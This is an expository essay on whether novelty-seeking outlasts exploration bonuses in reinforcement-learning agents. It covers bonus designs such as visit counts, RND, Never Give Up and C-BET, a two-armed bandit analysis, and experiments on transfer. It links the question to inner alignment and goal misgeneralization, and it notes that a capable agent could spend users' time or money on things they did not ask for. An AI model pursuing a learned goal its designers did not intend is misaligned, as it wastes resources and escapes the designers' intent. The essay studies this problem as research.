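# Does Novelty-Seeking Become a Lasting Goal in Trained Agents?

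## What it would mean for novelty-seeking to become a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can miss something much better, so designers often add a bonus for reaching situations the agent has rarely encountered. This helps most when the ordinary reward is rare. By the time the bonus stops, the agent may have learned to explore only when exploring is useful, or it may have come to prefer the unfamiliar for its own sake. In the second case, it would keep seeking novelty even when that meant giving up ordinary reward and nothing it found could be of use.

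### Reward, value and the need to explore

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the policy earns more reward.

More counts in training than the next reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount on the later ones:

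G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and such an agent has no reason ever to pay for information, because the cost of exploring falls now and the benefit comes later.

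An agent needs to explore because it does not know in advance how its environment works and can find out only by acting. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* gives the everyday example of choosing a restaurant. The old reliable one yields a good meal but no new information, while a new one risks a worse meal but might turn out better than any known so far. The crudest way for an agent to explore is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Murphy also describes a more directed method, an exploration bonus that is large when the agent has seldom tried an action in its current state. The algorithm adds this bonus to the ordinary reward, which encourages the agent to try what it does not yet know.

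The task reward, often called "extrinsic reward" in the literature, is given for doing what the designers want. The novelty bonus is an additional reward and one kind of intrinsic reward. Designers compute it from visit counts or a predictor's errors, and it normally shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

People use "novelty", "surprise" and "information gain" loosely, but the differences matter here. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three. Novelty measures how rarely the agent has encountered a state. Surprise measures the mismatch between what happened and what the agent expected, given where it was and what it did. Information gain measures how much an observation improves the agent's model of its world, and it falls to zero when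 nothing is left to learn.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) defines a state's novelty as the negative logarithm of the share of all past visits that went to that state. A state that received 1 in 100 visits scores 4.6, and a state that received half of them scores 0.7. The formula does not measure whether a visit teaches the agent anything. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes novelty, which is detected by checking memory, from surprise, which is detected by comparing an event with an expectation. An event can therefore be unexpected without being new. Meeting an old friend in a foreign airport would be an example.

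The distinction between novelty and surprise is not settled. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classifies a bonus that falls with the square root of the visit count as surprise, while *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) places novelty and surprise on a continuous spectrum controlled by a single parameter. For the question of lasting goals, this dispute matters less than how both differ from information gain. An agent facing a screen of endless random pictures keeps meeting rare, unpredictable states while learning nothing, which is the noisy-TV problem. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that artificial agents seeking information gain eventually lose interest in such a source, whereas agents seeking novelty or surprise stay attracted to it. The difference is less clear in practice, since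 Mantiuk and colleagues found that one of their agents, rewarded for information gain, fixated on randomly moving walls. Still, in principle, information-seeking fades in a world that stays the same, while novelty-seeking need not.

### The link to inner alignment

Whether an agent ends up seeking novelty for its own sake is a concrete case of a larger worry. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what a training process optimises a system for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person picked a design that does so, but the cap has no objective. A neural network may be like the cap, or it may contain a search process with its own objective, which no programmer wrote and which training produced because it scored well. Inner alignment is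 the problem of making that objective match the reward used in training, and outer alignment is the problem of making the reward match what the programmers intended.

In one toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. Pursuing "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earns the same reward. To find out which goal the agent learned, researchers have to test it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in such a new setting, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

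If the novelty bonus was part of the reward, an agent with novelty as a goal has learned what training rewarded. Any failure is then one of outer alignment, because the designers wanted the task done and meant the bonus only as a training aid. If training rewarded only the task, or if the bonus faded long before training ended, the agent's novelty goal does not match its reward, which is an inner alignment failure. Users would notice little difference, because in both cases a capable system would spend time or money on unfamiliar things they did not ask for.

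### Habit, instrument or drive

An agent that still seeks out unfamiliar things after training may be acting from an exploratory habit. Such a habit repeats behaviour that once led to novelty, even in familiar circumstances, without tracking what is new. For example, an agent that earned bonuses by opening doors may keep opening them, including doors to rooms it has already seen many times.

An agent's novelty-seeking could be instrumental exploration, meaning that it explores only because, and only as long as, it expects the information to increase its reward. This needs no novelty bonus. Murphy notes that policies with memory typically do not plan to gather information, but that such behaviour can arise through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent with memory on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones while acting in them.

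Novelty-seeking could instead be a standing drive, a learned preference for novelty itself, for which the agent gives up task reward even when the information is worthless. This definition describes behavior, so an agent can have a standing drive whether or not some part of its network represents novelty as a goal. The definition also leaves open whether the agent runs an internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues hold is a fact about a system's structure and not about its inputs and outputs.

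"After training" is ambiguous as well. Developers may freeze the weights when they deploy a system. Reward then has no route to the policy, and the agent's output, in the words of Hubinger and colleagues, "no longer depends on the base objective", their term for the training criterion. Switching off the bonus at that moment changes nothing in the agent, unless it receives the reward as one of its inputs. It would be odd if novelty-seeking stopped overnight, and so its persistence is weak evidence of anything beyond successful training. (An agent with memory can still change course with frozen weights, since it carries forward what it has seen.)

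Alternatively, the developers drop the bonus and keep training on the task reward alone. Detours that reduce the reward then tend to become rarer with practice, and novelty-seeking survives only where it reduces the reward only slightly, where it leads to enough reward to make up for the detour, or where training ends too early to remove it. The claim that novelty remains a goal despite further training is much stronger than the claim that a frozen policy still shows novelty-seeking.

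### A machine with two arms

A slot machine with two arms can illustrate the differences more clearly. The known arm pays 0.5 on every pull. The unknown arm either always pays 1, with probability 0.3, or always pays 0, so a single pull reveals which. The agent has T pulls left.

If it stays with the known arm, it collects 0.5T. If it tries the unknown arm first, that pull brings 0.3 on average. With probability 0.3 it has then found the better arm and collects 1 on each of the remaining T − 1 pulls; with probability 0.7 it goes back to the known arm and collects 0.5 on each. The average over the two is 0.65 a pull. So trying the unknown arm first changes the expected reward by

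0.3 + 0.65(T − 1) − 0.5T = 0.15(T − 1) − 0.2

The 0.2 is the expected reward lost on the first pull by trying the unknown arm, which averages 0.3, instead of taking a sure 0.5. The other term is the value of information, the expected gain in later reward from learning something now. Here it is a 0.3 chance of earning 0.5 more on each later pull. The sum is −0.2 with one pull left, −0.05 with two, +0.1 with three, and +0.55 with six, so trying the unknown arm is worthwhile when T is at least 3.

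An agent that counts only the value of information therefore tries the unknown arm when three or more pulls remain and never on the last pull (T = 1). An agent with a standing drive for novelty also places some value v on pulling an arm it has never pulled. It tries the unknown arm on the last pull if v is more than 0.2, and with two pulls left if v is more than 0.05. If the unknown arm was always the left one in training, an agent acting from habit pulls left regardless of T.

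When T is 3 or more, all three agents open with the same pull. If training consists mostly of long games, the reward hardly distinguishes between them, and someone watching those games can't tell them apart either. Telling them apart requires cases that training rarely or never contained.

### Three tests

Setting T to 1 in the example gives the worthless-information test, in which the agent can give up reward for novelty but nothing it learns can be of use later.

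For the removal test, suppose training added a bonus of 0.3 for the first pull of an unknown arm, which made trying the arm worth 0.1 net even on the last pull. The test removes the bonus and checks whether the agent still seeks novelty, either with its weights frozen or during further training on task reward. During further training, trying an unknown arm on the last pull loses 0.2 on average, so the agent has a chance to learn to stop.

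The new-setting test comes from the left-hand habit example, where researchers could swap the arms or replace them with wheels and buttons. More generally, they can place the agent in an unfamiliar world and see whether it seeks what is new there or only the kinds of object that earned reward in training.

| | Removal test | Worthless-information test | New-setting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory habit | Continues with frozen weights; further training wears it down where it costs reward | May pay the price if the familiar cues are present | Goes for the old kinds of object |
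| Instrumental exploration | Continues wherever information still pays | Declines, provided the agent can tell that the information is useless | Seeks what is new as long as that can pay |
| Standing drive | Continues with frozen weights; may or may not survive further training | Pays, up to some limit | Seeks what is new, useful or not |

Behavior in the new setting distinguishes a standing drive from a habit, and behavior on the last pull distinguishes it from instrumental exploration, so evidence for a standing drive has to include both. The harder version of the removal test then shows whether the drive lasts. Task scores are a poor substitute for these tests. Mantiuk and colleagues, for instance, pretrained agents on intrinsic reward alone and then tested them in new environments with only task reward, which is much like combining the removal and new-setting tests. But they compared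 how well the agents performed, and an agent that has stopped exploring can still perform well because it learned a good model of the world.

Psychologists have long compared how people explore in short and long games. In the Horizon Task, described in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, participants choose between two options with hidden but fixed pay-offs, and they have either one choice or six. With a single choice, they cannot benefit from what they learn. A recent protocol, in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, starts each game with four compulsory draws, split either evenly or three to one, so that experimenters control how much less a participant knows about one option than the other. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that, in a related task,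 people picked an option they knew nothing about more often when more choices remained. Instrumental exploration would produce that increase, but it would not explain any exploration that remains when only one choice is left.

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) put explicit prices on information. Participants played a lottery for 20 cents and could pay 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents to see cards that revealed the result during the wait. They knew the cards could not change the result. Someone who values information only for its use would never pay, yet some participants paid even 5 cents, though they paid less often as the price rose. They were paying for information rather than novelty, but the same design would work for an agent choosing whether to try an unfamiliar arm. Varying how much reward the agent must give up would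 also measure how much it values novelty, not just whether it does. In the two-arm example, an agent that declines the unfamiliar arm on the last pull has shown only that its v is no more than 0.2, and it might still choose that arm if it had to give up less reward.

### Why paying on the last pull proves little

An agent that gives up reward for novelty at T = 1 may be wrong about what it stands to gain. Suppose all its training games were long, and it acts on the last pull as if ten remained. It then expects to gain 1.15 from the unknown arm, by the formula above, and behaves like an agent with a strong drive for novelty even though it cares only about task reward. Information was useful throughout its training, so it never learned that information is sometimes useless.

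Optimism about the arm itself has the same effect. If the agent puts the chance of a good arm at 0.6 instead of 0.3, pulling it beats the sure 0.5 even on the last pull, even if the agent values neither novelty nor information. Optimism and novelty-seeking can also be confused in studies of people. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that the model that best fitted participants' choices gave novel pictures higher initial values than familiar ones. It calls the difference a novelty bonus, but the higher values could equally mean that participants expected novel pictures to pay more.

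Curiosity in general can be read the same way. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines it as a desire for information that has no immediate tangible benefit, and suggests that people may acquire this desire, as a species or while growing up, because information is generally useful. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking* goes further and argues that people generally pursue useful information even where researchers had attributed the behaviour to non-instrumental curiosity.

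Experience should correct a mistaken belief that information is useful, but it need not remove a preference for information. In Bennett and colleagues' experiment, participants bought the useless information about as often in the last of seven blocks as in the first, which is some evidence against a simple misunderstanding. The same check is harder to interpret for a trained agent. The obvious way to teach it that information is worthless on the last pull is to train it on many last pulls with task reward alone, but this also penalises the drive that the test is meant to find. If the agent then stops giving up reward for information, it may have corrected a belief or lost a preference, and its choices would not show which. A cleaner design would first teach the agent to recognise the end of a game through choices that involve nothing new, such as whether to invest in a tool that helps only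 later. It would offer the unfamiliar arm only once the agent reliably stops investing on its last move.

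## Agents paid a novelty bonus on top of their task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the combined reward on which the agent trains as

r = e + i

where e is the task reward for a step and i is the bonus. Whether the agent goes on seeking novelty once i stops depends partly on how the designers compute i, and partly on what training strengthened in the network while the bonus was still coming in.

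### Counting visits and imitating a random network

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. On the Nth visit, the agent receives β/√N, where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that early algorithms counted visits to state-action pairs in this way, which let researchers prove bounds on how well the agent learns.

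Counting doesn't work well when the agent's observations are images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. One solution is to use a program that assigns a probability to each observation, then calculate an effective count, called a pseudo-count, from how much that probability changes after one more sighting (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*).

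Burda and colleagues use prediction error instead. Their method, random network distillation (RND), has two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the images the agent has collected and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it is large for images unlike any the predictor has trained on.

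RND trains a network to imitate a meaningless but fixed function of the image, so there is always a right answer to learn. With a bonus for failing to predict what happens next, there may be no right answer. Burda and colleagues tried such a bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of connected rooms in which points are rare, and the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so no network could reliably predict which side of the doorway the agent would land on. This is an example of the noisy-TV problem. The agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 with RND and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no bonus.

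### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that reset

A lifelong bonus compares the current state with everything the agent has seen in training, so it fades in a finite world. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) observes that such a bonus "eventually becomes exhausted", and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading signal as one drawback of random network distillation (RND).

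An episodic bonus rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the current episode, which is one run of the task, such as one game. The agent in *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) has a memory that starts each episode empty and stores a summary of every observation. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n measures how many similar summaries are already in memory. A room that the agent has entered in thousands of earlier games earns the same episodic bonus as a brand-new one if it is equally new in this game. The full bonus multiplies this amount by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5, computed with RND. The factor falls to 1 as the world becomes familiar but never goes lower, so the bonus never disappears.

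### What a single update strengthens

In a common family of methods, policy gradients, each update changes the network's weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. G is the return that followed, usually minus an average, and α is the step size. The bonus enters only through G, so it makes the update larger or smaller, but the direction depends on what was active in the network when the agent acted.

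Suppose a tiny policy has two inputs. One is 1 when a door is in view, and the other is 1 when the agent's memory holds no record of the room behind it. The policy opens the door with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs. Both weights start at 0, so this probability is initially 0.5. The agent opens a door to an unknown room and receives a bonus of 1. With a learning rate of α = 1, both weights rise by 0.5, because both inputs were active. The agent will now open a door to an unknown room with probability 0.73 and a door to a familiar room with probability 0.62. The bonus has made the agent more likely to open any door, and especially a door to an unknown room. Without the second input, it would have raised the probability equally for all doors.

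More training can separate a preference for doors from a preference for unknown rooms. If the agent keeps opening doors to familiar rooms when another action would earn more reward, later updates lower the weight on doors but not the weight on unknown rooms. This requires a policy that can distinguish new rooms from familiar ones, and many policies trained with a bonus receive no direct signal of novelty. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) computes the bonus in a separate network that has no access to the agent's memory, and the bonus affects the policy only through weight updates. The *Never Give Up* agent, by contrast, receives its previous bonus as an input, so it could learn to act on novelty directly.

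The type of bonus probably matters too. With a lifelong bonus, the training updates themselves can track what is new. For example, they strengthen the route to room 7 until reaching it no longer earns a bonus, then strengthen the route to room 8. The policy at any moment may encode only a route. With an episodic bonus, the agent has to avoid retracing its steps within a single game, while its weights may hardly change. To do that well, it has to keep some record of where it has been. An agent trained on an episodic bonus is therefore more likely to learn a general preference for the unfamiliar, while one trained on a lifelong bonus is more likely to learn a habit of following particular routes.

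### Whether agents come to want their reward

Since 2022, alignment researchers have debated an argument that a trained reinforcement learning agent usually isn't trying to maximise its reward. According to this argument, reward changes the network, but the network need not represent reward at all. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that spot litter and pick it up. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because nothing in its training strengthened pressing buttons. Some theorems guarantee that learning ends in a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which is impossible in a large world. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanied the reward, such as litter ending up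 in bins.

Critics object that reward and task rarely coincide so neatly. The trainer might also press the button when the robot has only hidden the litter. A policy that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to earn reward would then outscore a policy devoted to tidiness, and gradient descent would tend to favour it. Defenders can answer that training favours such a policy only if the agent tries hiding litter, and a robot that cares about tidiness might avoid trying. But trying new things in case they turn out well is useful in a complicated environment, so training should strengthen that tendency, which would lead the agent to cases where reward and task diverge. The disagreement is then largely about how often the agent encounters those cases in training.

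If the argument is right and agents learn to pursue what came before the reward, novelty-seeking is more likely to outlast a novelty bonus. An agent that wanted the bonus itself would lose interest in unfamiliar rooms once it learned that the bonus had ended, but this would be no reason to stop for an agent that had come to want the rooms themselves.

### When wandering pays better than the goal

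Novelty can also displace the task while the designers are still paying the bonus. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix things people want for themselves with things they want as a means. A novelty bonus does this deliberately. The essay *Goal Hijacking* considers a goal that ends the episode in a world with an endless supply of new states. If the goal is worth R and each new state pays b, an agent beside the goal can take R now or wander forever and collect

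b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Wandering is better when the bonus b is greater than R(1 − γ). With R = 10 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.1. Delaying the goal by one step reduces its present value from 10 to 9.9, and any bonus above 0.1 more than makes up for that loss. The same is true at every later step, so the agent never finishes.

The distance to the goal makes no difference if the agent also earns b per step on the way there. If the agent already knows the route and earns no bonus along it, wandering becomes more attractive as the distance grows, and the threshold falls to about 0.037 for a goal 100 steps away. Agents that discount future reward less are also easier to distract. With γ at 0.999, the threshold for an agent beside the goal is only 0.01.

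*Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that shrink with the number of visits, on the grounds that their total is then finite. But the total of a 1/√N bonus grows without limit, at roughly 2√N over N visits, and Viteri and colleagues give an example in which every policy's undiscounted total from a count-based bonus is infinite. The remedy works in a finite world because the bonus per step eventually drops below the threshold. With β = 1, the bonus for a state is less than 0.1 after 100 visits, so a world of 1,000 states takes about 100,000 visits to reach that level throughout. In an endless world, or with an episodic bonus, the bonus per step may never drop below the threshold.

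The inequality describes the best possible policy, and training does not always find it. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested agents on an invisible path that they had to discover by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the end. In one version they added a tiny reward for stepping back onto known tiles. Collecting it forever would have been worth about 0.16, far less than reaching the end. Average success rates for the five network designs with memory still fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. The added reward was the opposite of a novelty bonus, but the result shows that a small, steady reward can displace a task even when that reward is well below the threshold. Adding an episodic novelty bonus raised the success rates of two of the designs back up, to 55 and 62 per cent.

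A novelty bonus can also lead an agent to pass up a chance to learn. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and keeping a display running that shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count-based bonus chooses the display. This is a theorem about the best policies, so better training would not change the choice.

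### Signs of too much exploration

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that agents with an added bonus tend to over-explore because the bonus "persists in the estimate of Q", the agent's running estimate of the return from taking an action in a given state. Each time the agent takes the action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed. If an old bonus has inflated Q by 1, and each update closes a tenth of the gap, the agent needs 22 more tries to bring the excess below 0.1. Until then, it keeps returning to a place that no longer earns the bonus. Morere and Ramos present this as a known weakness of such bonuses to motivate their own method. The mechanism is sound, but it draws the agent back to particular places that used to be new, so it is closer to an exploratory habit than to a lasting drive to seek novelty.

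Burda and colleagues report that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high. The agent was still receiving that bonus, so it was doing what its reward favoured, even though the behaviour looks like a taste for novelty.

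Some evidence also suggests that a bonus can interfere with a good task reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded each step of progress along the invisible path, adding an episodic bonus called E3B lowered success in four of the five designs with memory, in one case from 75 to 61 per cent. A second bonus, NovelD, which is given only on the first visit in an episode, did much less harm and raised one design's success rate from 67 to 82 per cent. However, a lower success rate could mean that the bonus disturbed learning rather than that the finished agent explored too much.

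### Why reward shaping is safer

Designers have long added rewards to guide an agent towards a goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Malegaonkar and colleagues cite a result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell, which establishes when such an addition leaves the best policy unchanged. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a fixed number to each state. Suppose Φ is 0 in room A and 5 in room B, with γ = 0.9. Walking from A to B earns 4.5, and walking back costs 5. Discounted by one step, that cost is also 4.5, so the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ of the starting state (if the potential is bounded, and zero wherever an episode ends). Every policy pays that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

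Unlike potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus is normally not subtracted when the agent goes back. An agent that moves from A to B and back receives 1/√N for each visit and keeps all of it. The bonus also depends on the agent's history, while Φ depends only on the state. NovelD comes close to potential-based shaping because it subtracts a fraction of the current state's novelty from the next state's. But it replaces every negative result with zero, so the agent loses nothing by returning to a familiar state. Malegaonkar and colleagues confirm that neither NovelD nor E3B has the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

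In 2003, Wiewiora related this kind of shaping to giving the agent different initial value estimates. A shaped agent behaves like one that started out with optimistic estimates for certain states, which experience can correct. A novelty bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for, so more experience with that reward won't undo the change.

### Turning the bonus down

The most direct remedy is to multiply the bonus by a weight that falls during training. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may pull policies away from the best solution, and they prefer a bonus based on information gain, which they prove fades by itself. However, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues object that once a state is no longer novel, nothing encourages the agent to return to it, even if there is more to learn beyond it. Designers therefore have to match how fast the bonus fades to how fast the agent learns.

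Constrained optimization adjusts the bonus's weight automatically. One version trains a second policy on task reward alone and requires the main policy to earn at least as much task reward. The standard way to enforce this is to add a penalty with a multiplier λ, which grows while the main policy falls short. Task reward is then weighted by 1 + λ, so the relative weight of the bonus drops from β to β/(1 + λ). λ can stay near zero if exploring helps, but if the bonus only distracts the policy, λ keeps rising until the bonus has little effect. *Goal Hijacking* instead proposes limiting how far the policy's behaviour may depart from that of a reference policy trained without the bonus. The constraint in Caron and colleagues, by contrast, requires a minimum amount of exploration, so it would not switch the bonus off.

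*Never Give Up* keeps the bonus and separates the policies. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that exploration becomes part of the agent's value estimates and "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore train one network to estimate values for a whole family of reward mixtures

r = e + βi

with β running from zero up to a maximum. The network receives the current β as an input. To perform the task, the agent acts on the estimates for β = 0; to gather experience, it also uses the others. The exploring policies discover places and skills from which the task policy can learn, because they share the same weights. The agent averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, a game in which the RND agent had found no positive reward at all.

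Morere and Ramos get a similar switch by learning two value functions, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choosing actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero stops the exploration immediately. Burda and colleagues also estimate the two returns separately, but they use the estimates only to train a single policy, so deleting the exploration estimate after training would not change that policy.

### What a bonus-free score leaves open

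These methods work because designers no longer need one policy to be good at both exploring and performing the task. They also make it harder to learn whether novelty-seeking persists. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that researchers typically train on the sum of the two rewards but measure performance on the task reward only. A good score from the β = 0 policy shows that a policy trained on the task reward alone can do the task. No one has removed the bonus from the exploring policies in the same network, which may seek novelty as strongly as ever.

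*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* offers somewhat closer evidence. It reports that agents first learned to collect more of the episodic bonus, then collected less of it once they began to find the task reward. An episodic bonus does not run out, so these agents were passing up novelty that would still have been rewarded. Whatever preference for novelty they had learned gave way to the task reward. But the bonus was still available and training was still changing the policy, so the result does not show what the agents would have done without the bonus.

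Studies that stop the bonus and then measure exploration itself are hard to find. Researchers have moved exploration policies to new environments without the bonus, but mainly to see whether this speeds up learning there. A direct test could take two copies of the most exploratory policy in a *Never Give Up* agent, freeze one, and train the other further on task reward alone. The experimenters would count how many unfamiliar rooms each copy entered and compare both with an agent that had learned the task equally well without ever receiving a bonus. Because the *Never Give Up* agent also receives the bonus signal as an input, they would have to decide what to replace it with. If the input drops to zero, the agent may treat every room as familiar, and its behaviour could change because of that false signal rather than any loss of interest in novelty.

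## An exploration policy moved to new worlds without its bonus

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents to explore without giving them any task, then froze the policies and measured what the agents did in worlds where exploring earned nothing. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), combines the easier version of the removal test with the new-setting test. The agents had never received task reward, so they could not have learned to explore because it raised that reward, as some agents do. Any exploring beyond what random actions would produce had to come from habit or a standing drive.

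### A bonus for rare changes

For a step that takes the agent from state s to state s′, C-BET pays

1/(N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the number of times the agent has met the new state, as seen from where it stands. N(c) is the number of times it has met the change c that the step made to its surroundings, measured as the difference between the 360-degree views before and after the step. Turning on the spot, walking into a wall and trying a locked door without a key all leave this view the same, so they all add to the count for "no change", which quickly becomes very large.

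The bonus is large only when both counts are small. If the state and the change are both new, the agent gets 0.5. If the state is new but the agent is seeing the change for the 99th time, it gets 0.01. Opening a locked door gives a larger bonus than picking up a key because the agent must find the key first, so it opens locked doors less often.

If the counts never reset, the bonus would shrink towards zero everywhere, and without a task reward all policies would then be equally good. Resetting them at the start of each episode causes a different problem, which Parisi and colleagues illustrate with a world of four states. The agent starts in A. It can go to B and then shuttle between B and C, or it can go to D and stay there. If every episode starts with empty counts, shuttling between two new states always earns a larger bonus than staying in one, so the agent never visits D. If the counts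 reset at random moments instead, they usually carry over from earlier episodes. B and C then lose their advantage, and the agent tries D as well. In the experiments, each count reset with probability 0.001 at every step, or about once in 1,000 steps, while the longest episode lasted 640 steps.

### Grid worlds and houses

The first experiments used MiniGrid, a family of small worlds made of square tiles, with rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. MiniGrid generates a new layout for every episode. The agents trained in three of these worlds on the bonus alone. Parisi and colleagues then tested the policies in ten worlds, seven of them new, before any task training. In some of the new worlds the keys were inside boxes, which had never happened in training.

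The researchers counted unique interactions, meaning pick-ups, drops and openings that changed the world in a way the agent had not already caused. Repeatedly picking up and dropping one key in the same spot counts as two unique interactions. They also recorded how often a policy happened to reach the goal of a task it had not been given.

The C-BET policy kept interacting with objects in all ten worlds and reached the goal at least some of the time in each. Policies trained on an ordinary visit count reached goals mostly in the familiar worlds. In the mazes with hidden keys, they handled many objects but seldom reached the goal. Policies trained on three other bonuses, including RND, did little better than random ones. These bonuses depended on networks that learn to make predictions, and MiniGrid's rules are so simple that the networks soon predicted everything and the bonus disappeared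 before the policies had learned much.

The second set of experiments used Habitat, a simulator of photorealistic interiors. Agents trained in one apartment and then explored seven new scenes in episodes of 500 steps. The C-BET policy visited more than twice as many distinct positions as any baseline. In many scenes, the baselines did worse than random movement.

Some of C-BET's lead comes from the random resets, which the competing bonuses did not have. When Parisi and colleagues added the same resets to the plain visit count, the resulting policies reached the goal in an average of 28 per cent of episodes across all the MiniGrid worlds and training regimes, compared with 34 per cent for C-BET. Still, only C-BET transferred well to the mazes with hidden keys.

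### Novelty, or keys and doors

The frozen policies went on exploring, as expected, but what they sought in the new worlds is more informative. Parisi and colleagues argue that some objects are interesting whatever the agent has seen before, such as a doorbell, which people still feel drawn to press after pressing hundreds of others. They did not set out to create a pure taste for novelty. A policy that learned to find such objects interesting would go to keys and doors because they are keys and doors, which is an exploratory habit.

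In some of the results, the agent learned to repeat whatever action had earned the bonus. One variant rewarded only rare changes and computed them from the agent's own field of view instead of the panorama. Turning always changes what is in front of the agent, and 70 per cent of the resulting policies' actions in new worlds were left or right turns. In another experiment, the training world contained a small version of the noisy TV, a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent performed the "drop" action, from any distance. The share of "drop" actions rose from 6 to 13 per cent for the C-BET policy and from 6 to 22 per cent for the policy trained on visit counts.

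The same experiment shows that success rates can be misleading. After training with the ball, the visit-count policy reached goals 18 per cent of the time instead of 10. It spent fewer of its actions opening and closing doors and walked forward more, but it had not become more curious in any useful sense.

A policy that opens boxes, picks up keys and unlocks doors would get through the mazes with hidden keys without any interest in novelty. The agents had never found a key in a box, which makes these mazes look like better evidence for a general drive, but the three training worlds contained every kind of object that appeared later. These policies therefore never had to choose between a familiar kind of object and an unfamiliar one. Other agents trained in a single world that lacked some of the objects. Their policies transferred less well, but a lower success rate can't show whether a policy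 ignored the unfamiliar objects or tried them and failed.

Exploration in the houses is harder to explain as habit, because the agent can only walk and turn and has nothing to pick up or open. A habit of walking straight could explain some of it, since the bonus discouraged turning and an agent that walks straight until something blocks it will cover much of any building. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Parisi and colleagues computed changes from the agent's own field of view, so that turning counted as a change, the policy covered less ground but still more than the baselines.

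None of these runs included the worthless-information test. The frozen policies gave up no reward by exploring, so a slight preference, or none, would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

### Knowing what is new

An agent can seek what is new to it only if it has some record of where it has been. The C-BET policy never received the counts as input, so the record had to be in the agent's memory or in the world itself.

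Some of what the agent has done is visible in the world. An open door looks different from a closed one, and a key the agent has taken is no longer on the floor. A policy with no memory could therefore score many unique interactions by opening closed doors and picking up keys. But a room the agent has only walked through looks the same as before, so that policy couldn't tell it had been there.

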